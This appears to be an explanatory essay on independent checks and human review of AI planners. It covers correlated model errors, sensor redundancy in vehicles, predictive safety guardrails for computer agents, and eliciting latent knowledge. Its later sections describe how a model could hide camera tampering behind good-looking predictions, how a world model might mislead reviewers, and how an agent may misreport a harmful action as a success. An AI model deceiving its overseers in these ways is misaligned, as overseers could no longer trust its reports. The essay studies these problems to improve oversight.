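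The correlation between two models depends on the task, so a developer can't rely on a single figure for each pair. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different set of 62 tasks.

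A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are different. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, but a leading model and a weaker open one had only 0.07. Suppose a planner misses 1% of hazards, and misses follow the same pattern. A strong checker that also misses 1% would leave 0.43% of hazards undetected by either. For a weak checker that misses 3%, the general form of the joint-miss formula gives

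0.01 × 0.03 + 0.07 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.15%

Although the weak checker misses three times as many hazards on its own, about a third as many get past the pair. But it would probably raise more false alarms.

### Separate channels in vehicles

Many vehicles combine their camera, radar and lidar data into one world model. This helps when one sensor is weak, but it doesn't provide an independent check, because the combined model can still leave out an object that several sensors recorded. Uber's software combined data from all three, and its single set of predictions was wrong.

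*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes two channels, each able to drive the car safely without the other. One would use cameras and the other radar and lidar. Mud on a lens would then affect only the first, and a metal plate that confuses the radar only the second. The proposal assumes independence and multiplies the failure rates. If each channel were as safe as a human driver, with a crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, the pair would have

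(2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The design is sensible, but the estimate is too optimistic. With a correlation of only 0.01, the joint probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the estimate.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes a more careful argument, which requires only approximate independence and treats misses and phantom objects separately. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, for example, but cameras tend to miss real objects, while lidar tends to report false ones because its pulses bounce off droplets. The two are then less likely to miss the same car, but the vehicle still has a poor camera view and a lidar that may trigger unnecessary braking, so it should slow down or stop driving autonomously.

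Some hazards are hard to detect even with sensors that seem different. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, which makes them more likely to miss the same object. The shuttle's kitchen chair is such an object, so a camera would complement the lidar better than a radar would.

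Faults outside the sensors can also affect both channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen images and delays that corrupt data before the software combines it. Two channels might share a computer, a map or an estimate of the vehicle's position, much as the autopilot and GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* shared a compass and speed log.

### Deciding which channel prevails

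A second channel protects people only if the system acts on its warnings. Suppose each channel misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe scenes. The table compares two rules for braking. The figures in brackets are for a correlation of 0.1 between the channels for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Hazards missed | Needless braking in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1% | 1% |
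| Brake if either channel detects a hazard | 0.01% (0.11%) | 1.99% (1.89%) |
| Brake only if both detect it | 1.99% (1.89%) | 0.01% (0.11%) |

Braking only when both models give a warning nearly doubles the number of missed hazards, which defeats the purpose of an independent check. Braking when either model gives a warning nearly doubles the number of false alarms, which adds up because safe scenes are far more common than hazards. In 10,000 scenes with 100 hazards, braking on either warning catches about one more hazard than using a single model, but also brakes unnecessarily about 98 more times.

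Needless braking can be dangerous. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms, but they show why Uber worried about sudden stops. Uber's solution, suppressing braking for one second, was much worse. After Uber removed the suppression and limited its tests to 40 km/h (25 mph), it reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms.

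Older systems switch to a safe state when their two channels disagree, so they don't have to decide which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden that turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could fly and land safely using backup procedures.

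A car has no equally simple safe state. Stopping is usually safe in a quiet street, but not in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. Uber and Volvo therefore agreed that the circumstances should determine which system had priority. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it relies on software to judge the circumstances correctly. That software should not depend on the world model it is checking.

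The shuttle could respond to disagreement in stages. If only the second channel detects something in the lane, the shuttle could slow from 50 to 30 km/h and mark the spot on the attendant's screen. The attendant would know where to look for the chair and have more time to see it. The shuttle could reserve hard braking for an object that stays in its path as it gets closer. Covering 50 metres at the lower speed takes about 2.4 seconds longer, so even 98 extra false alarms would add only about four minutes over 10,000 scenes.

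## Human review of predicted consequences as oversight of AI planners

People who supervise an AI agent on a computer can often take as long as they need to review a plan, because the agent can wait for approval, whereas a shuttle attendant may have only a second or two to stop a bad one. Suppose someone asks an office agent to free up disk space, and it proposes deleting a folder called "old exports". The preview shows the folder gone and 40 gigabytes free, but not that the payroll program reads a file in that folder on the last day of every month.

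### The case for inspecting predictions first

Many AI systems turn an observation directly into an action, with no separate prediction for a person to look at. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different design in the paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The other two are a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task. The system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, then adjust the plan to lower it.

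LeCun has kept to this idea. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he presented the aim as systems that are "steerable and safe". In a later talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he again called for systems that learn world models and plan actions to fulfil an objective.

This design allows human review but doesn't depend on it. The world model predicts the result of a plan before the actor carries it out, so a reviewer can see the prediction on a display and reject the plan if the outcome is bad. This matters most for actions that can't be undone.

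People also judge outcomes more easily than actions. Few managers could read the command that deletes a set of folders, but most would object to a predicted screen in which this year's accounts are missing. If reviewers keep seeing predicted outcomes nobody wants, engineers can correct the cost module without retraining the world model.

*From Control to Foresight* (2026) extends the idea by having an agent present several simulated futures, each with its risks, trade-offs and uncertainties. The office agent's reviewer could then compare deleting the folder with compressing it or moving it to another disk.

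A forum post about the 2022 paper, *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, raises two doubts. A badly chosen cost function could lead a powerful planner to cause a catastrophe, and training might give the world model or another module goals of its own. Human review helps with the first problem if the bad outcome appears in the preview. It helps much less with the second, because a world model with its own goals might produce misleading predictions.

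Human review also faces a practical difficulty because a planner doesn't need predictions that people can read. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a computer agent that predicts the useful consequences of an action as latent states and never generates the next screen. It chose actions better than agents that predict pixels, and ran much faster. A developer who wants a readable preview may therefore have to accept a slower system or build the preview separately.

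### What a safety guarantee requires of the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework meant to give stronger assurance than a reviewer's approval. It combines a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of acceptable effects) and a verifier. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

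The guarantee applies only relative to the world model, so under their definition the model should cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. If the specification for the office agent is that no business program stops working, the model has to include the payroll program. Otherwise, a verifier could produce a logically valid proof that deleting the folder is safe.

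The paper ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and a model that experts have fully audited is at Level 3. A separate scale for specifications puts human judges who rely on their intuitions at Level 1 of 7. Having a person decide whether a learned simulator's plan preview looks acceptable would therefore rank near the bottom of both scales.

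One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps. The policy should then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, that is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Weakening a guarantee this way is sensible, but someone has to establish ε by comparing the model with the world.

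They also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an expert can dispute a written assumption. But if the model leaves out a payroll program, the expert has to think of payroll unprompted.

For complex domains, the paper suggests having language models write the world model as a readable program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how faithful such programs are. Of 135 world models of games, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The language models tended to add structure to games, and most left out expected structure when modelling open-ended situations. The benchmark is small and hand-made, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but passing the mechanical check was poor evidence that a world model was complete.

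Testing predictions against real outcomes is better, but it matters which outcomes the developers test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines generated game models that developers accept once the models predict every move correctly in randomly played games. As with the shuttle's 1,000 routes, a model that passes this test can still be wrong in the rare positions that a strong planner seeks out.

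### People judging imagined behaviour

Researchers began testing human feedback on imagined behaviour several years before the current computer agents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that first learns a simulator of the environment, then uses it to generate behaviour for a user to label as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels, and a planner uses it with the simulator to choose actions.

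ReQueST searches for informative examples instead of showing random ones. It looks for behaviour that the reward model rates very high or very low, behaviour that several copies of the reward model rate differently, and behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled. The highly rated examples are especially useful for oversight because they let the user correct a mistaken reward before an agent acts on it.

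In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap in the opposite corner of a square. During training it started far from the trap, so agents trained only on real movements never learned about it. When the researchers moved the starting point close to the trap, those agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could simulate the agent anywhere in the square. Its reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap.

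The users in these experiments were programs that knew the correct labels, so the results don't show how well people would do. The simulator in the navigation test was a simple rule that the researchers wrote by hand. It included the agent's position but not the trap. The simulated user supplied the missing information by labelling certain positions as unsafe, as a reviewer would who remembered where the rug was.

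*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the method with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching two red blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a simulator on the resulting 15,000 recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the simulator and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

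In the arena with the open edge, ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. All of the falls under ReQueST were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ordinary agent learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. This is good evidence that people can teach an agent about danger from imagined scenes, though with some loss in performance.

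The experiment is weaker evidence that human reviewers can spot what the simulated scenes leave out. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it would probably see them. Apples also flickered in and out of the scenes, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours.

The contractors had instructions to give a neutral score to any clip too blurry to understand, and to assume there was no apple if they were unsure. Those rules are reasonable for teaching an agent to collect apples, but they would be dangerous in a safety review, because a hazard hidden in the blur would get the same score as an empty floor. A reviewer who can't tell what a prediction shows should refuse the plan or ask for more information.

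Rahtz and colleagues considered using the simulator to check whether the finished agent was safe. They concluded that a simulator would need to stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment, and that theirs did neither. They chose some settings by running agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task.

The method also relies on warning signs that appear before any harm is done. Removing every recording with an unsafe state from the simulator's training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety, probably because contractors could still penalise the agent for approaching the edge. Some hazards have no such warning sign, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor lets go.

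### Simulating a computer agent's next action

Several recent systems predict what a computer agent's action will do before the agent takes it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades the computer's own version of Python while setting up a programming project. The project then runs, but the upgrade breaks other services that need the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

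SafePred gives a language model a description of the current screen, the recent steps, the agent's plan, the proposed action and written safety policies. The language model predicts the next screen and the longer-term effects, then lists any policies the action would violate. If the risk is too high, SafePred blocks the action and gives the agent guidance for a new attempt. SafePred scored above 97.6% on its safety measure in two sets of tests.

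That score is impressive, but it covers only risks that the tests include and the policies describe. The office agent's screen shows nothing about the payroll program, so SafePred would have to guess that a folder called "old exports" might still be in use. A good language model might well do so and recommend a check, but the same reasoning would apply to almost every old folder.

Other systems predict the screen itself. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) found that agents benefited more from knowing that a menu had opened than from an accurate picture of its icons. *PrecogUI* (2026) predicts only the type and position of each item on the next screen, and treats an action that barely changes the layout as probably ineffective. Its developers acknowledge that this can misjudge confirmation dialogs, where clicking "Yes" may change a great deal on the disk while barely changing the screen.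 *SeerGuard* (2026) adds a risk assessment to its predictions for phone agents and screens the user's instructions for harmful requests.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions help. Agents did office-style digital tasks with no prediction, with predictions they could request and were free to ignore, or with a compulsory check that could block an action. The table gives scores out of 100 for keeping within the rules, with task completion in brackets.

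| Agent | No prediction | Optional prediction | Compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 (83.6) | 73.4 (84.4) | 85.1 (82.4) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 (88.1) | 70.1 (88.2) | 72.2 (88.2) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 (85.7) | 62.5 (84.2) | 74.5 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 (89.8) | 75.1 (83.3) | 78.3 (85.2) |

The compulsory check improved the safety score of all four agents, so the paper's title fits the optional predictions better than it fits the check. Results on simulated household tasks were more mixed. With the check, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM.

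A higher safety score doesn't show that the predictions were right, however. When the researchers reversed the predictor's verdicts for Qwen, so that it blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky, the safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7, which left the agent few opportunities to break the rules.

The researchers also compared the predictions directly with recorded runs. As with the rice forecasts, overall accuracy was often fairly high even when the predictor missed many risky actions. Several predictors detected a much smaller share of risks when they had to look beyond the current action, and some of the more accurate predictors missed more risks than less accurate ones. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) likewise warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

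Agents sometimes treated a missing warning much as people treat an empty display. In one run, an agent published a document without further checks after a forecast of zero risk. Agents without a predictor sometimes worked out similar risks for themselves. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often predictions replace an agent's own caution.

Most of these systems send the prediction to another program or back to the agent. A person might use it better, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It reports, from interviews and observations with 12 people, that users could describe overseeing an agent less closely but might not notice it at the time. A follow-up experiment recorded where 36 people looked while a coding agent gave them work that was correct, was visibly broken or had hidden flaws.

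### When the model holds a fact that the preview leaves out

The office agent's preview could omit the payroll failure for two reasons. The world model may predict that the payroll program will fail, but the preview shows only the folder and the free space. Or the model may have no information about payroll.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the general form of the first problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates it with a model that predicts what cameras will record. A planner searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering, since predicting the images requires that information, but the predicted images show happy people. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* includes the abstract of a talk by Christiano, which gives a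 more ordinary example of a video model that may infer the positions and speeds of objects just to predict the next frame.

The obvious solution is to train the system to answer questions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why that may not work. Developers can reward an answer only on the basis of what they can observe. Two kinds of system could then earn the same rewards:

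honest answer = the system's own best estimate of the fact
evaluator's answer = what the evaluator would conclude from the available evidence

Suppose the developers ask 1,000 questions during training and judge every answer correctly. A system that gives honest answers and one that predicts the evaluator's judgement can both score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the scores give the developers no reason to prefer the honest one. When a later action tampers with the cameras, the honest system reports the tampering, while the other describes the happy people in the footage.

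Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system is honest, even when the feedback is perfect. Such training might still produce an honest system, but the developers couldn't be certain that it had. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes the search for patterns in a model's activations that reliably indicate the truth, even when its output may not.

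### When the model lacks the fact

Even a perfect solution to that problem would not reveal a fact the model lacks. An honest system reports its beliefs accurately, but those beliefs can be wrong. If the office agent's model contains nothing about payroll, the agent may honestly answer "no" when asked, "Will this break anything?"

| What the model contains | What the preview shows | What would help |
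|---|---|---|
| The payroll failure | The failure | The reviewer can already refuse |
| The payroll failure | Only the free space | A more honest report, or a reading of the latent state |
| Nothing about payroll | Only the free space | The payroll schedule, a realistic test or the payroll staff |

Computer screens often don't show the facts needed to predict the next screen. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) builds pairs of situations in which the model receives the same input and action, but the computer's hidden state differs, and so does the correct next screen. Generating better images can't make up for the missing information, just as it can't for the two shuttle scenes that share an observation.

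After an accident, investigators could try to find out whether the model lacked the information that a folder was in use or the preview failed to convey it. They could collect the model's latent states for many folders, label which folders were in use, and train a probe to predict the labels from the states. The labels have to come from the computer's logs, not from the model's own predictions. If the probe succeeds on new folders, the model held the information and the preview left it out. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

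The remedies also differ. Asking an honest system more questions can uncover facts that the reviewer didn't know to look for. But if a model was trained on colour images, its answers about the temperature of the wax would still be guesses, even if they were honest.

### Will more capable models omit less?

Supporters of this kind of oversight can reply that omissions will become rarer as models improve. Dalrymple and colleagues make a version of this argument. The most worrying scenarios involve AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could hardly do without an accurate picture of the world. If AI becomes that dangerous, they reason, sufficiently accurate world models should also be possible.

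Much of this is right. In the apple experiments, more data steadily improved the simulator, although the gains seemed to level off at about 100,000 recordings, and the researchers attributed the remaining errors to the model's design. The November 2026 tests did not use the most capable agents available, so stronger ones may predict risks better. A capable agent can also look for missing information. It could check which programs had recently opened the folder before deleting it, and the payroll program might then appear in the preview.

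A system can be very good at its tasks without accurately modeling everything its actions affect. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that strong performance requires an accurate model only of the changes that matter to the agent's goals. An agent that has freed space on thousands of disks probably predicts free space extremely well. But if nobody ever scored it on whether payroll ran, its success is weak evidence that it models payroll accurately.

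The argument from danger has the same gap. A planner powerful enough to do great harm must model what its plan needs to succeed, but its world model may include little about who else the plan affects. Even if the system has an accurate world model, the preview may come from a different one.

Greater capability also changes how people use a system. Suppose a new model reduces the share of plans with a serious omitted consequence from 1% to 0.1%, and the company responds by letting it carry out 100,000 plans a month instead of 10,000. There are still 100 such plans a month, but reviewers now have to find them among ten times as many plans. They will probably also look less carefully because they have seen the model improve.

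To know that the rate has fallen to 0.1%, the company needs evidence of what happened after the agent carried out the plans. By the earlier rule for a run with no misses, it would have to check about 3,000 plans and find no omission. It would have to use complaints, logs from other programs or an independent checker rather than the agent's own reports, because an agent whose model omits payroll may record the deletion as a success.

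Running an action in a copy of the system is another way to get such evidence. Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen, replacing each prediction with the result of carrying out the action in a separate test environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. The test covered one action at a time, so it could miss harm from later steps, and it could detect only violations that its safety checks covered. A copy of the office computer would reveal the payroll failure only if it included the payroll program and ran until the end of the month.

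The company could instead move the folder to another disk for five weeks and delete it only if nothing goes wrong. That frees the same 40 gigabytes straight away. If the payroll program needs the file, it will fail on the last day of the month, and someone can put the folder back.
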